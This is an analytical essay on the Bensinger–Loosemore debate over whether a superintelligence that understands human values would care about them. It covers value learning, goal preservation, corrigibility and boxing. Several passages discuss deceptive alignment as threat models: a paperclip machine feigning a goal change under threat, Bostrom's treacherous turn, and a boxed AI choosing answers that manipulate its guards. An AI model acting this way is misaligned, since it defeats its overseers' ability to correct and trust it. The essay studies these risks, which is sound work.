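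Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user has 1,000 distinct wants and the AI can correctly predict 900 of them, so it scores 90%. If it rebuilds the user as someone with ten wants and predicts all ten, it scores 100%. The commenter argued that this AI fails because it is smarter than its programmer, not dumber. It found a higher-scoring option that the programmer hadn't considered.

The programmer mistakenly made understanding the user a terminal goal, when it should have been a means of serving the user. One repair is to define the goal by what the user meant when speaking, which the AI can't change by rebuilding the user afterwards. This fixes the example but creates a new problem if the user later changes their mind, and it's unclear how many more repairs the programmer would need.

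Another commenter thought that an AI given orders in English would have a motive to misread them. On this view, the AI is maximizing its current opinion of how well the world fits the sentence, so it could decide that "Make everyone happy" means "Set your own score to the highest possible number".

A reply pointed out that this misreads the word "current". When the AI considers changing how it interprets the sentence, it judges the result by the interpretation it has now. By that standard the change makes nobody happier, so the AI has no reason to make it. The same reasoning applies to improvements. An AI that takes "happy" to mean "smiling" will expect a better interpretation to lead to fewer smiles, and will have no reason to adopt it. To avoid this, the goal has to refer to what the sentence actually means, and the AI has to treat its present reading only as an estimate to improve. This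 is much more specific than "do what I mean", and nobody in the thread showed how to code it.

### Whether the programmers mean anything definite

A goal that refers to what the programmers meant also assumes that they meant something coherent. The commenter who recommended caring about intentions was told that this works only if the programmer has intentions "coherent enough to be cared about."

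Quanta Magazine (2020) reports a similar worry from AI researchers, that people often don't know what goals to give their machines because they don't know what they want. For example, Dorsa Sadigh says people on the street would answer "collision avoidance" if you asked them what an autonomous car should do. A car that never leaves the garage avoids every collision, but nobody wants that. Yet most people have never decided how many minutes of delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk, so even a very intelligent machine could not discover what they had decided.

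A commenter in Bensinger's thread imagined asking an honest AI of roughly human intelligence how to make it friendlier. The AI replies that it doesn't really know what the commenter means, because the commenter doesn't really know either.

Bensinger answered the doubt about coherence by saying that some reconstructions of a person's intentions are much truer than others, and that an approximation is fine as long as it doesn't "ruin everything forever". The car example supports him to some extent. People who say "collision avoidance" may not have settled the trade-off between speed and risk, but they certainly didn't mean that the car should stay in the garage. The commenter replied that this assumes what is in question, because perhaps no consistent statement of his intentions would come close enough, and everyone would do better to ignore him and listen to someone else.

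Bensinger then set a lower target, a decently fun world. He argued that such a world would still be pretty good if nothing better were safely available, and that it must be possible because not everyone now alive would be better off dead. The commenter agreed, but added that settling for a decent world when a wonderful one is available would mean giving up a great deal.

I think Bensinger has the stronger argument in this exchange, as long as the AI doesn't have to find a single perfect answer. He still considers even a merely decent world a very small target. Incoherent preferences are no more of a problem for route A than for the other routes, because programmers on route C would have to write down the same inconsistencies, and an AI on route B would find them when it studied those preferences.

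### Inspecting the AI's concepts and asking questions

One commenter offered two proposals for keeping people involved while the AI worked out what they meant. In one, the AI builds its own system of concepts for describing the world. The programmers examine the system, correct it where necessary, and then state their command in terms of those concepts. If the AI's concept of happiness includes people on a dopamine drip, they can fix this before giving the order. Another commenter thought inspecting the concepts would be worthwhile even if nobody dared to let the AI act, because a system of concepts that no human had created could be fascinating and useful to study.

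This would spare the AI from interpreting English, because the programmers would do the translating. But they would need to be able to read the concepts and notice errors in cases as far from their experience as Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces.

The other proposal gives up on a foolproof understanding of meaning. The AI gets a reasonably good one, together with a very good system for keeping track of several possible meanings and asking which is right. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the user meant one thing and −1,000 if the user meant another. Asking costs 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. If *q* is the probability of the bad reading, the expected values are:

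acting at once: 10(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*

asking first: 10(1 − *q*) − 1

If the AI asks and the answer is bad, it drops the plan and avoids the loss of 1,000. Asking is better than acting at once whenever *q* is greater than one in a thousand. An AI like this would stop to ask even when it was 99% sure, which is what we would want when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The calculation only accounts for readings that the AI has thought of. If the AI gives the correct reading a probability of zero, it never asks about that reading. A related suggestion in the thread was for the AI to treat everything people say as evidence of what they would have told it if they could think faster. A single misleading remark would then carry little risk, because the AI would have plenty of other evidence to correct it.

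An AI that asks about everything would also be exhausting to use. It could instead predict most of the user's answers and actually ask only a few questions. Yudkowsky (2015) discussed this kind of "pseudo-genie" with someone who argued that it would fail catastrophically only if its predictions were inaccurate or if a genie that really asked would fail too. Yudkowsky accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong", but noted that people may behave differently when they haven't seen the previous 99 questions. Someone who had worked through them all might have learned enough about the plan to object.

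Both versions also need the right numbers in the calculation. The AI asks because it counts a plan that the user didn't mean as a loss of 1,000. An AI that counted only paperclips would ask only while the answers helped it make more. Another participant suggested leaving the AI uncertain about its own utility function, so that it would look for the right one with human guidance. Someone pointed out in reply that the programmers would still have to specify what makes a utility function the right one, which would take an almost complete account of Friendliness.

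## Why the superintelligence cannot repair its own starting goals

Bensinger's seventh problem with route A is that nobody can ask a superintelligence what code to build it from. Programmers who can't write an account of Friendliness therefore can't leave the job to the superintelligence, even though it will understand people far better than they do. Bensinger calls this a special source of confusion and spends most of the rest of the post on it.

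The confusion comes from using the word "AI" for two machines that exist at different times. Neither the seed AI nor the people who write it fully understand human values. The superintelligence that grows out of the seed will understand them, but by then it will already be acting on goals that descend from the seed's code. Similarly, parents can't ask their daughter how to raise her, even though she may grow up to be an expert on raising children. Bensinger made a similar comparison in a later comment about MIRI's early views, noting that people can instill their moral values in an heir but that this doesn't happen automatically.

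He accepts that programmers could delegate most problems to a Friendly AI. The one problem they can't safely delegate is how to code the seed AI so that it becomes one they can safely delegate to.

### "When you're smart enough, become Friendly"

Bensinger considers a proposal that seems to avoid the timing problem. The programmers would tell the seed AI to drop its starting values and rewrite itself to be Friendly once it is smart enough to understand Friendliness. They would only have to write that instruction now, and the superintelligence would work out later what Friendliness means.

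To turn this instruction into code, the programmers need a test of whether the machine is smart enough yet, a test of whether a proposed set of values is Friendly, and a step that replaces the old values with the new ones. The test for Friendliness causes the trouble. Suppose they describe each candidate set of values to a panel of people, and the machine adopts the set the panel rates highest. A superintelligence may find values that sound wonderful but would have terrible results, or a description so persuasive that the panel would approve of anything. Even if it knows the programmers would be appalled, it adopts those values because the rating is the test they gave it. To forbid misleading descriptions, the programmers would have to write a test for "misleading" too.

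Bensinger compares such criteria to landmarks on a road map and warns that if one of them is a bit off, "we lose the world." He grants that the finished machine could solve the theory of Friendliness, rewrite itself to be Friendly, and simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would wish they had written the seed differently. But these abilities don't help unless the seed's code gave the machine a reason to use them to become Friendly.

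The proposal could still work. A test for Friendliness can be much shorter than what it picks out, just as an instruction can refer to human values without listing them. Bensinger shows that the programmers need the right criteria before they start the machine and can't get them from the superintelligence, but these criteria are less than a complete theory of human values.

### Why the machine would keep the goals it has

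A machine that is able to change its goals still has to decide whether to do so, and it makes that decision with the goals it has now. If *V* is the set of values it might adopt, it scores the change as

EU(adopt *V*) = Σ P(*o* | it pursues *V* from now on) × U(*o*),

where U is its present utility function. The new values affect the forecast of what will happen, but the old ones do the ranking.

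Take a paperclip machine with three options and some invented numbers:

| Option | Paperclips expected (billions) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Keep its goal and install better planning software | 1,200 | 0 |
| Become Friendly | 5 | 100 |

A Friendly machine would still make a few paperclips, because people use them. The paperclip machine may be able to fill in the right-hand column perfectly, but it makes its choices using the middle one. It therefore installs the planning software and does not make itself Friendly.

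Humans are a partial precedent, since people who learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce don't usually conclude that they should have as many children as possible. One commenter pointed out that people use birth control to have sex without having children, which an effective designer in evolution's place would never have allowed.

Another participant objected that people's goals do change and that they are often glad of it. His own had changed massively several times, and he didn't recall resisting the changes that came with puberty. But someone who looks back on puberty with approval is judging it by the goals it left them with. Someone replied by asking whether he would want to stop caring about a person he cares about now. Most people would refuse, even if they knew they wouldn't mind afterward. The puberty example does show that people guard their goals less carefully than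 the paperclip machine does. The argument applies to an AI only to the extent that the AI guards its goals as an expected-utility maximizer would.

There are also exceptions for machines that do resemble one. A machine might have the present goal of making its preferences match someone else's more closely, and it would score the right change highly. This is the kind of machine the programmers would like to build. One commenter in a later LessWrong discussion argued that a machine might also change its goals under threat. If the programmers are certain to destroy the paperclip machine unless it becomes Friendly, keeping its goal yields no paperclips and becoming Friendly yields 5 billion. But the machine could also pretend to change, which would yield 1,000 billion paperclips if it worked. Pretending is therefore better than changing whenever its chance of success is above 0.5%.

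A critic in the thread complained that MIRI wanted to settle an AI's goals in advance, even though "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, requires flexible goals. The complaint is reasonable. The machine guards its goals only because of how it scores its options, and the programmers could choose another way of scoring them. They might add a bonus of 1,000 for accepting any change of goals that they order. Becoming Friendly on their orders would then score 1,005, so the machine would accept. But quietly making paperclips would score only 1,000, so the machine would gain by behaving badly enough to provoke the order. A bonus of exactly 995 would make it indifferent, but the programmers would need to know its forecasts precisely to set that bonus.

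### Why a capable AI may come first

None of this would matter much if researchers learned to build a Friendly seed AI before anyone could build a powerful one. But Bensinger gives three reasons to expect that people will learn to make a decent artificial programmer before they learn to make an excellent artificial ethicist.

Bensinger calls one of these reasons research inertia. He doubted that the many people working on general AI would ever all realize at once that they should move their resources to Friendliness. Some work on the problem did follow. "The Value Learning Problem" was one of seven core papers in which MIRI set out its first research agenda, around 2014 and 2015. But in *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a discussion record published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one participant guessed that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was "some massive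 kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". That is very different from what someone would design with safety in mind from the beginning. If the guess is right, a theory of safe design might not apply to the AI that arrives first. Inertia is still the least secure of Bensinger's reasons, since it depends on how people choose to spend their time and money.

Another reason is what he calls disjunctive instrumental value. Intelligence is useful for nearly any goal, so a bank, an army and a hospital all have some reason to want a more intelligent machine. Friendliness in his demanding sense is useful for very few goals. The machine in the table above wants better planning software because the software would help it make more paperclips, but it would also want the software if its goal were diamonds or a slightly defective version of human happiness. So if a careful project makes a small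 error in the goal, the machine is left with its reasons to become more capable, but not with a reason to fix the error.

The remaining reason is incremental approachability. Even if an AI's first version is clumsy, it only has to be slightly better than a human at improving AI for each gain to help produce the next. Humans can already rewrite software productively but can't perfectly work out what humanity would want, so the first ability evidently doesn't require the second. Bensinger describes Friendliness, by contrast, as "an all-or-nothing target". He writes that a half-good being that edits its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good.

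That last remark fits badly with the argument about goals. A half-good being that judges changes by its present values has no reason to drift toward 40% or 60%. It would try to stay at 50%, or improve if its good half included a wish to be better. The remark makes more sense for a seed that hasn't yet learned to rewrite its code while keeping its values fixed. In the thread, Bensinger mentioned this as one of two ways a roughly Friendly AI might stop being Friendly as it approaches superintelligence. The other was that its values had never been quite right and its new powers made the flaw much more obvious.

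All three reasons also depend on a seed AI being able to improve itself far and fast enough to matter. Alexander Kruel, one of Bensinger's main critics in the thread, did not believe it could.

### Reality corrects beliefs but not values

According to the post, it is easy to reward a machine for reasoning well and hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. In the thread, Bensinger developed this into probably his strongest argument for expecting capability without Friendliness. If an AI has a false picture of itself or its surroundings, "reality will bite back," but nothing comparable happens if it doesn't value human well-being.

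Suppose the paperclip machine builds a bridge to carry steel and believes it can hold 500 tons, but the limit is 300. The machine sends 400 tons across, the bridge collapses, and it revises its belief. It would have learned the same lesson if it had wanted the steel for hospitals. Now suppose it also gives no weight to the lives of the truck drivers. If the bridge holds, the steel arrives on time, and nothing about the delivery conflicts with the machine's indifference. If drivers start refusing the work because the route is too dangerous, the machine learns that it needs to make the route safer to get its steel. That is a new belief about drivers, and the machine will stop acting on it when it can replace them with robots.

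In a later LessWrong discussion, a defender of the argument added that abilities tend to come together in a way that values don't. A reasoning flaw that makes a machine bad at psychology will probably make it bad at economics too, but a machine can care less about people without being any worse at predicting the motion of stars. A machine with half of the useful abilities also has a use for the rest, while having half of human values gives it no similar reason to acquire the others.

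The same commenter imagined an AI whose makers want it to fill the universe with diamond. It instead acquires the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but believes that making diamonds is the best way to pursue that goal for now, perhaps because its makers want diamonds. As long as it holds that belief, it makes diamonds as diligently as the AI they wanted, and nothing selects against it.

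The complexity of human values is a much bigger obstacle to giving an AI the right goals than to teaching it what those values are. The world economy is extremely complicated, but programmers don't have to type in a description of it for an AI to understand it. They can give the AI good methods of reasoning and enough knowledge to get started, and it will learn the rest. It can learn about human values in the same way, but programmers can't use this shortcut to make it want something complicated.

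The contrast between beliefs and values has limits. The machine can discover that a belief is false only if the belief makes some difference to what it observes. A false belief about what humanity would want after a thousand years of reflection could go uncorrected for a very long time. People can also penalize bad behavior during training, which is the basis of a more recent objection to Bensinger's view. Another participant in the later discussion argued that some values do endanger the agent that holds them, because an agent whose goals threaten everyone around it is likely to be destroyed or modified. That is true while the others are strong enough to do it. As with the truck drivers, though, the machine may learn from punishment what it can get away with and still keep the same goals.

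### Getting help from an AI that cares approximately

One commenter accepted much of this but asked whether the programmers needed perfection. Perhaps they could build an AI that approximately cares about their intentions and keep it from improving itself too fast, or perhaps self-improvement is slower than MIRI expects. The programmers could then use the AI fairly safely to solve other problems, including how to control such AIs better and eventually how to build a Friendly one.

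This proposal avoids the seventh problem as Bensinger states it, because the programmers ask an existing, weaker machine how to build the next one, rather than asking a superintelligence how to build its own seed.

Bensinger replied to a similar suggestion that an AI of low intelligence could safely help with the theory of Friendliness but might not be smart enough to get the right answer, while a highly intelligent one would be more useful and more dangerous. So the plan needs an AI clever enough to contribute something its makers couldn't have found themselves but too weak to defeat their precautions. Bensinger doesn't show that no such AI exists, and in many fields a research assistant can be useful without being able to take over the laboratory. But the most useful contribution might require a good understanding of human psychology, which an AI would also need in order to deceive people.

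In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky was skeptical of a later version of the plan, in which AIs would do humanity's "alignment homework", the research needed to make an AI's goals match what people want. He imagined a machine playing the part of a thinker as intelligent as himself who spends a thousand years on the problem. If it's difficult to get trustworthy work out of that machine, he wrote, the proposal fails at the first step. A commenter arguing with him, joshc, did not think the humans who started such a process could restrict the AIs' options. The AIs would therefore have to be trustworthy as well as clever, and someone would have to make the first ones trustworthy.

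Whether that is feasible depends largely on how many mistakes the programmers can make without disaster. A commenter in Bensinger's thread warned of something like Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which being corrected gives the AI a motive to conceal how much it differs from its makers. A long record of successful corrections would then be poor evidence that the next version is safe. Years later, another LessWrong commenter, discussing their disagreements with Yudkowsky, thought that his emphasis on the "first critical try" understated how much people can learn from tries that aren't critical. Slow growth supports this view, since it allows more of those tries and makes each new machine more like the last one people tested.

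### Boxed and honest advisers

The programmers might instead build a very intelligent AI and allow it only to give advice. A commenter suggested aiming for "boxedness" rather than Friendliness, with an AI that never affects anything outside, say, a one-kilometer cube near the MIT campus. This seemed at least as easy as getting its morality right. Someone replied that it was probably somewhat easier, but that the programmers would still have to ensure that the AI kept its goals while it improved itself, or it might stop respecting the box.

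Some information also has to leave the box for the AI to be useful. One participant argued that people who could trust such an AI to tell them how to build a Friendly AI would already have a Friendly AI. Another answered, "You don't have to trust it, you just have to verify it." The first participant thought this underestimated the danger, because an AI able to design something that satisfies human values would understand people well enough to predict what they would do with each possible answer, and could choose the one that led them to do what it wanted. The other replied that knowing everything about physics doesn't let anyone walk through walls, and that an accurate model of a person doesn't guarantee that some sentence will make them open the box.

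The two also disagreed about role-playing experiments in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Some of the AI players had won, but the skeptic noted that nobody had seen the logs and that a real guard could get up and leave. These games are weak evidence about either claim.

How far people can verify an AI's advice depends on the question. A simple program can check each step of a proof, regardless of who wrote it or why. But if people ask for the design of a Friendly AI, they have to check that the design is Friendly, and they asked because they didn't know how to tell. They might do better to ask for many small results that they can check separately, though they would lose some of the speed that made a superintelligent adviser attractive.

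Another suggestion was to program an AI to write documents explaining how it would make people happy, so that people could inspect the plan before it was carried out. In reply, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's example of asking Deep Blue why it recommends moving a pawn. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, with a numerical score at the end of each. A person can't read that, so the machine needs some way of choosing what to leave out. The resulting summary may make people confident in the plan without helping them find its flaws.

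An honest AI would be a better adviser. The commenter who imagined asking an AI how to make it friendlier also asked how much smarter it would have to become to give an answer that people would approve of if they could see the results. An honest AI might at least admit that it didn't know, and it wouldn't choose its words to manipulate the listener. It could still be wrong, and its makers would have to build the honesty into the seed. But honesty looks like a smaller target than all of human value, so aiming for honesty may be one of the more promising ways to divide up the problem.

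### Cooperation without Friendliness

A commenter also disputed Bensinger's claim that Friendliness helps with hardly any goals, citing the anarchist Peter Kropotkin and the biologist Lynn Margulis, who both wrote about the value of cooperation in nature. Bensinger replied that humans cooperate with one another without being Friendly. The commenter answered that if people had thrived for millions of years among "UnFriendly" neighbors and institutions, Friendliness was evidently not necessary for human flourishing.

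Bensinger replied that people are weak compared with a superintelligence, which is why they haven't destroyed the planet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading with a neighbor is worth 10 to someone, robbing them successfully is worth 100, and a failed robbery is worth nothing. A purely selfish person trades as long as the chance of a successful robbery is below 10%. A superintelligence's chance of success might be close to 100%. Another participant said he had killed all the wasps in a nest in his attic, and that he was superintelligent compared with them.

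The critic is right that institutions can produce good results from people who are far from perfect. One commenter suggested giving great power only to bodies with checks and balances, or raising everyone's intelligence together so that nobody gets far ahead. These may be sensible ways to avoid concentrating power, and Bensinger's reply doesn't refute them, because it applies to a world in which one machine has already become much stronger than everyone else, as MIRI expected would happen.

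Another suggestion was to look for "Instrumentally Friendly" AI, whose goal would be easier to program than Friendliness but might make Friendliness useful to it. For example, an AI that wanted an accurate record of how a free and flourishing humanity would live over the next million years would have a reason to protect humanity's freedom and well-being. But it would protect them only while that was the best way to get the record. If it could get an equally good record by simulating people, it might have no further use for the real ones, and a goal that rules out all such substitutes may be as hard to specify as Friendliness.

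### How close is close enough?

Much of the argument depends on what happens when programmers get the values nearly right. If Friendliness is all-or-nothing, an AI with nearly right values is no safer than one that doesn't care at all. But in the exchange about incoherent intentions, Bensinger accepted an approximation that produced a merely decent world.

The two statements are compatible if the acceptable region is very small compared with all the goals an AI might have but contains more than one point. Bensinger seems to think this, since he said he was much more worried about people missing the target entirely than about them missing its exact center. "All-or-nothing" is then an exaggeration, and the size of the region matters a great deal.

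Suppose that a good outcome depends on five criteria, that the programmers have a 95% chance of getting each one right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the world can survive one error, the chance of an acceptable outcome rises to almost 98%. With more criteria, the difference becomes much larger:

| Number of criteria | Chance that all are right | Chance that at most one is wrong |
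|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |

If up to five errors in 50 criteria are tolerable, the chance of success is about 96%. Programmers working with the same care could be almost certain to fail or likely to succeed, depending on how many errors the target allows.

Some errors may matter more than others. MIRI's example of an alien species with too little capacity for boredom is meant to show that a single missing value can ruin everything. Other mistakes might only make the world's music worse. If only two of the five criteria are essential, the chance of getting both right is about 90%. The errors also may not be independent. A programmer who misunderstands one part of human psychology may get ten criteria wrong for the same reason, and one good method of learning values might be enough to make them all correct.

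An AI whose goal is to do what its programmers intended will correct a mistaken estimate of their taste in music, but an AI has no reason to correct a mistake in the goal itself, as with the one that took "happy" to mean "smiling". Bensinger's case for an unforgiving target is much stronger for mistakes in the goal, though neither the post nor his comments give a way to estimate how likely programmers are to make one.

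## The objection that such a machine would be incoherent

Loosemore did not think the post had answered him, and in the thread he accused Bensinger of chasing a red herring. Bensinger treats him as proposing to make AI safe by having the machine work out what its instructions really mean and then follow them (route A). Loosemore said he had proposed no such plan. His 2012 article examined a scenario that other people had put forward, and he had made no claims of his own about how to build an AI's motivation.

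The complaint is partly fair. The passage Bensinger quotes contains no proposal, so his objections to route A don't apply to it. His distinction between what a machine believes and what its utility function ranks highly does apply, because in that passage Loosemore infers from a machine's behavior that it must be confused. Loosemore then rewrote the argument without the wording he thought had misled Bensinger. In the new version, he faults the machine for inconsistency rather than ignorance.

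### An AI that acts against its own description of its goal

The restatement goes like this:

1. An AI sincerely tells its programmers that its goal is to bring about a certain class of results, X, and describes what those results are like.
2. The programmers compare the description with the part of the program that selects actions, which Loosemore calls the goalX code, and the two seem to agree.
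3. One day the goalX code prescribes an action that violates every feature in the description.
4. The AI knows that goal code can be faulty, but it takes the action anyway.

Suppose an AI is meant to produce human happiness, and it has described happy people as busy with things they enjoy, free to run their own lives and glad of what the AI does for them. It then announces a plan to force everyone onto a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks an intelligent machine would recognize this clash with its whole description as very strong evidence of a malfunction. It would know that code meant to produce happiness can malfunction because people can describe such a class of results but can't list every member of it.

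He added that the goalX code would obviously contain a rule for such cases. The AI would compare the outcome of every action the code prescribed with the verbal description of X. If the two didn't match, it would treat the code as defective and shut it down for adjustment.

One critic thought this rule was a fail-safe and objected that a machine smarter than its makers would find a way around it. Loosemore answered that the check was part of X, not a safeguard added to the goal from outside, so the AI would want to carry it out as much as it wanted anything else. This is a good answer, because a machine has a motive to evade a check only if it wants something that the check prevents.

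Another commenter doubted that anyone could write the rule. Almost any new action differs in some way from a short description, so the AI needs to know which differences matter to people. A test that is too strict shuts the AI down whenever it tries something new, and a test that is too loose lets through some actions that people would hate. The AI might also decide that the goalX code defines the full meaning of the description, and then no action the code prescribes could fail the test.

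### What the goal code is for

One reply to the restatement was that "goalX code" could mean two things. The AI might store X separately as its goal and use the goalX code only as a means of achieving it. It would then correct the code as soon as it noticed that the code didn't serve X, as it would any other bad plan, and the commenter thought nobody at MIRI would deny this. Or the goalX code might be the only place where the AI has a goal. If that code now steers toward some other result, Y, the AI's goal is Y. It can know that its makers wanted X, and even that it once pursued X itself, without having any reason to return to X.

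Imagine two self-driving delivery vans whose routes lead into a lake. One stores a hospital's address and has a program that works out the route. If it detects water where the hospital should be, that is evidence that the route is wrong and a reason to compute another. The other van has only a list of turns, which its makers copied from a map to the hospital with one turn wrong. Nothing in this van represents the hospital as its destination. Even if we installed an encyclopedia in it, with an article about the van's own construction and the mistake in the list, it would still make the same turns.

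Loosemore's checking rule makes his AI like the van with the address, because the description of X takes precedence over the code. An AI built that way and working properly would not carry out the drip plan. Loosemore is right about this machine, and the commenter was also right that MIRI would agree with him.

Others replied that the AI's goal had never been X. One retold Loosemore's story with a different goal, Z. In this version, the AI describes its goal as X because it is lying, or because it isn't yet smart enough to describe its goal well, or because the programmers asked it to simplify a description that would otherwise take days. The programmers approve the description because the code is too complicated for them to understand. When the AI later does something that violates X, its action is fully consistent with Z.

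Loosemore objected that this changed the subject, because the people who told the story had stipulated that the AI was sincere. He recalled Muehlhauser saying on the radio that a superintelligence programmed to make humans happy might sincerely think it was doing so when it put them on a dopamine drip. The commenter replied that such a story had a faulty premise, since the difficulty lies in giving an AI the intended goal in the first place.

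By this point, Loosemore and his critic disagreed about very little. Both thought that an AI whose goal really was X would not behave like the one in the story. Loosemore therefore dismissed the story, while his critic wanted to tell it more carefully. The danger remains in the more careful version because it comes from an AI with the goal Z.

### Intent, description and code

Bensinger replied in the thread that the programmers have written a large block of code they believe will make the AI maximize human pleasure, and have probably made mistakes in it. Adding a comment that explains what the code is supposed to do would not fix those mistakes.

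The programmers' intent, most of which they have never put into words, may differ from the objective they state, and the code may differ from either.

Loosemore's check is meant to make the code match the stated objective. If it worked, the AI would find the programmers' coding errors, even if there were many, but it would not find a mistake in the description. Suppose the programmers forget to mention that happy people are free to refuse the AI's help. An AI that tries to match the description will then approve some plans that its makers would reject. The programmers could tell it to check the description against their intent as well, but then they need a way to make their intent the standard, which is the problem Bensinger started with.

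Later commenters argued about whether an AI would even notice the gap that the check is meant to close. One imagined an AI reading its own program and finding that it should maximize a quantity labeled "programmersSatisfied". Loosemore expected the AI to object that maximizing this quantity would not satisfy the programmers. The commenter thought the AI would more likely ignore the label, or take it as helpful information about what satisfies programmers. Someone replied by asking how anybody could know this without knowing how the AI was built, and why the commenter assumed it would want efficiency but not truth.

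The same dispute came up over a comparison with a black box. If a box squares its inputs, some mechanism inside it must do the squaring. Likewise, if an AI reports that its goal conflicts with its knowledge of the world, some part of its program must compare the two. The objection was that this assumes a goal system separate from everything else. A mind that uses one body of knowledge for everything, including deciding what to do, might not need a special component to make the comparison.

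Bensinger and Loosemore disagree about architecture. Bensinger's argument works well for a machine that keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, but Loosemore thought that nobody would succeed in building a general intelligence that way.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore developed that thought in his 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, where he called this class of scenarios logically incoherent. He presented it at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He argues that the frightening scenarios all assume one kind of machine, which he names the Canonical Logical AI. It represents the world with symbols that each stand for something definite, combines them into statements, assigns each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements by rules. A separate system holds its goals as statements of the same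 kind and chooses actions that maximize expected utility.

He claims that people who tell these stories also give the machine a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a machine can be uncertain about many things, but once it reaches a conclusion about what to do, it doesn't consider that its reasoning may be wrong. The story only works if the machine answers "I don't care" when its engineers point out that the drip plan conflicts sharply with the evidence and with their intentions.

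As evidence that others hold the doctrine, Loosemore cites the "Golem Genie" that Muehlhauser and a coauthor had described in 2012. It is extremely powerful and recognizes only precise rules and values, so it acts in ways that violate common sense. Loosemore thinks that any machine this capable would know better than to trust itself so completely. It would know that:

- many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries
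- new information can overturn what it now believes
- its probabilities contain errors
- updates to its reasoning engine may affect its conclusions in unexpected ways
- it has to cut its searches short, and may reach a different answer depending on where it stops

Loosemore argues that a machine that knows all this and still treats its conclusions as beyond question contradicts itself. He predicts that it would notice the contradiction, conclude that its design was defective and rebuild itself to take much more context into account. It would also store the code that checks its actions against its programmers' intentions as securely as it could. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would make itself safe.

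The doctrine deserves criticism, but the argument doesn't show that the drip machine needs it. Suppose the machine's goal is a high reading of activity in certain brain cells. It tests the drug on a small group before giving it to everyone, because its probabilities contain errors. It spends another week looking for a better drug, because it had to cut a search short. It might also ask the engineers to check its chemistry for mistakes. These limitations give it reasons to be more careful about how it raises the reading, but no reason to abandon the goal.

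The item about vague concepts is different if the AI's goal is human happiness in the ordinary sense. Such an AI should be unsure where happiness begins and ends, so ignoring the protests of several billion people would be as irrational as Loosemore says.

### Whether anyone believes in the doctrine

In 2015 Loosemore published a version of the paper on LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. A reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, answered, "No, it's not." It agreed that the doctrine was crazy, but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser held it. Like Bensinger's genie, the AI they described would understand the protests and update its beliefs without changing its goal.

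Loosemore answered that the phrase was only his shorthand for what Yudkowsky and others had explicitly written. They had described an AI that has massive evidence that an action conflicts with its goal statement but takes the action anyway because it reads the statement literally. Loosemore also reported that at the 2014 meeting Steve Omohundro accepted without hesitation that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. Omohundro is an AI researcher who argued that most goal-driven systems would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources. We have only Loosemore's account of that conversation, and it is unclear which sense of the doctrine Omohundro had in mind.

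A participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* pointed out that Loosemore had described two different machines. His definition described an AI that does something foolish because it thinks it is correct, while his later comments described one that realizes it is being foolish and is compelled to go on. Loosemore said he meant something close to the second, and blamed the confusion on the people who had proposed such an AI without working out what it would be thinking.

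Another participant suggested "value infallibility" or "goal infallibility" as a better name. On this view, an AI can treat all its beliefs as uncertain, but it doesn't regard its goal as something that could be mistaken. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a set of training data, no argument about true happiness or human rights will persuade it that it has misread the goal. An AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy can learn that it misunderstood them, and it will then change its behavior. But it still won't be persuaded to listen to all of humanity instead of the programmers.

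The new name makes the dispute much clearer by removing the apparent contradiction. Unlike a belief, a goal doesn't describe how the world is, so evidence can't show that it is false, though it can show that the programmers had a different goal in mind. One participant added that an AI would rewrite a goal for being false only if it had a higher-priority goal of finding the truth. But even an AI with that goal could accurately record that its makers had wanted something else and go on behaving as before, unless it also had the goal of doing what they wanted.

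A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion, *is the argument that ai is an xrisk valid*, made a similar point about whether a superintelligent Go player would reflect on its goal and give it up. To imagine having such an alien goal, the commenter supposed that they lived in a simulation and believed that real humanity, including their own children, would be tortured forever unless white won a game of Go. They then considered the reflections that might change such a player's mind. Keeping promises is useful for one's reputation, they reasoned, but the people in the simulation aren't real. Nothing could be more important than white winning. Consistent goals may well be better than inconsistent ones, but these goals are already consistent.

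The example is a little unfair, because this player cares about human suffering and believes that winning at Go prevents it. Someone could change the player's mind by proving that the threat was false. But the example shows how a person can understand every objection to a plan and remain unmoved without contradicting themselves.

### A concession about planning

When pressed in the 2015 discussion, Loosemore conceded that certain planning mechanisms would "absolutely" produce the crazy behavior in the scenarios. He wasn't worried, because he thought that such mechanisms go wrong all the time and that an AI that relied on one throughout its development "would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity".

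If someone could build a machine that behaves this way, the behavior isn't logically impossible. The objection then becomes a prediction that such a machine would never become powerful, which is close to the argument of the 2012 article. That may be true of machines that plan erratically, but the machine Bensinger describes plans extremely well toward the wrong goal, so each success helps it learn more about the world.

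One critic thought AIXI-tl was a mathematical counterexample to the claim that a general intelligence can't keep a narrow goal. AIXI-tl is a formal design for an agent that searches all programs up to a certain length and running time for the one that will earn it the most reward. It would be superintelligent by almost any standard, and it has no tendency to question its goal. But it needs far more computing power than anyone could build. It therefore counts against a claim about every possible mind, but not against the claim Loosemore cared about more, which was about machines that engineers could make.

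His supporters in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* pressed the point about real machines by asking "Which AI?" when a commenter wrote that an AI regards its goal as infallible. The commenter said this meant only that programs execute their code, and that if an AI can change its values, the process that changes them is its real, fixed value. The reply was that an unstable program also executes its code, yet if a paperclip machine crashes, we don't conclude that crashing was its goal.

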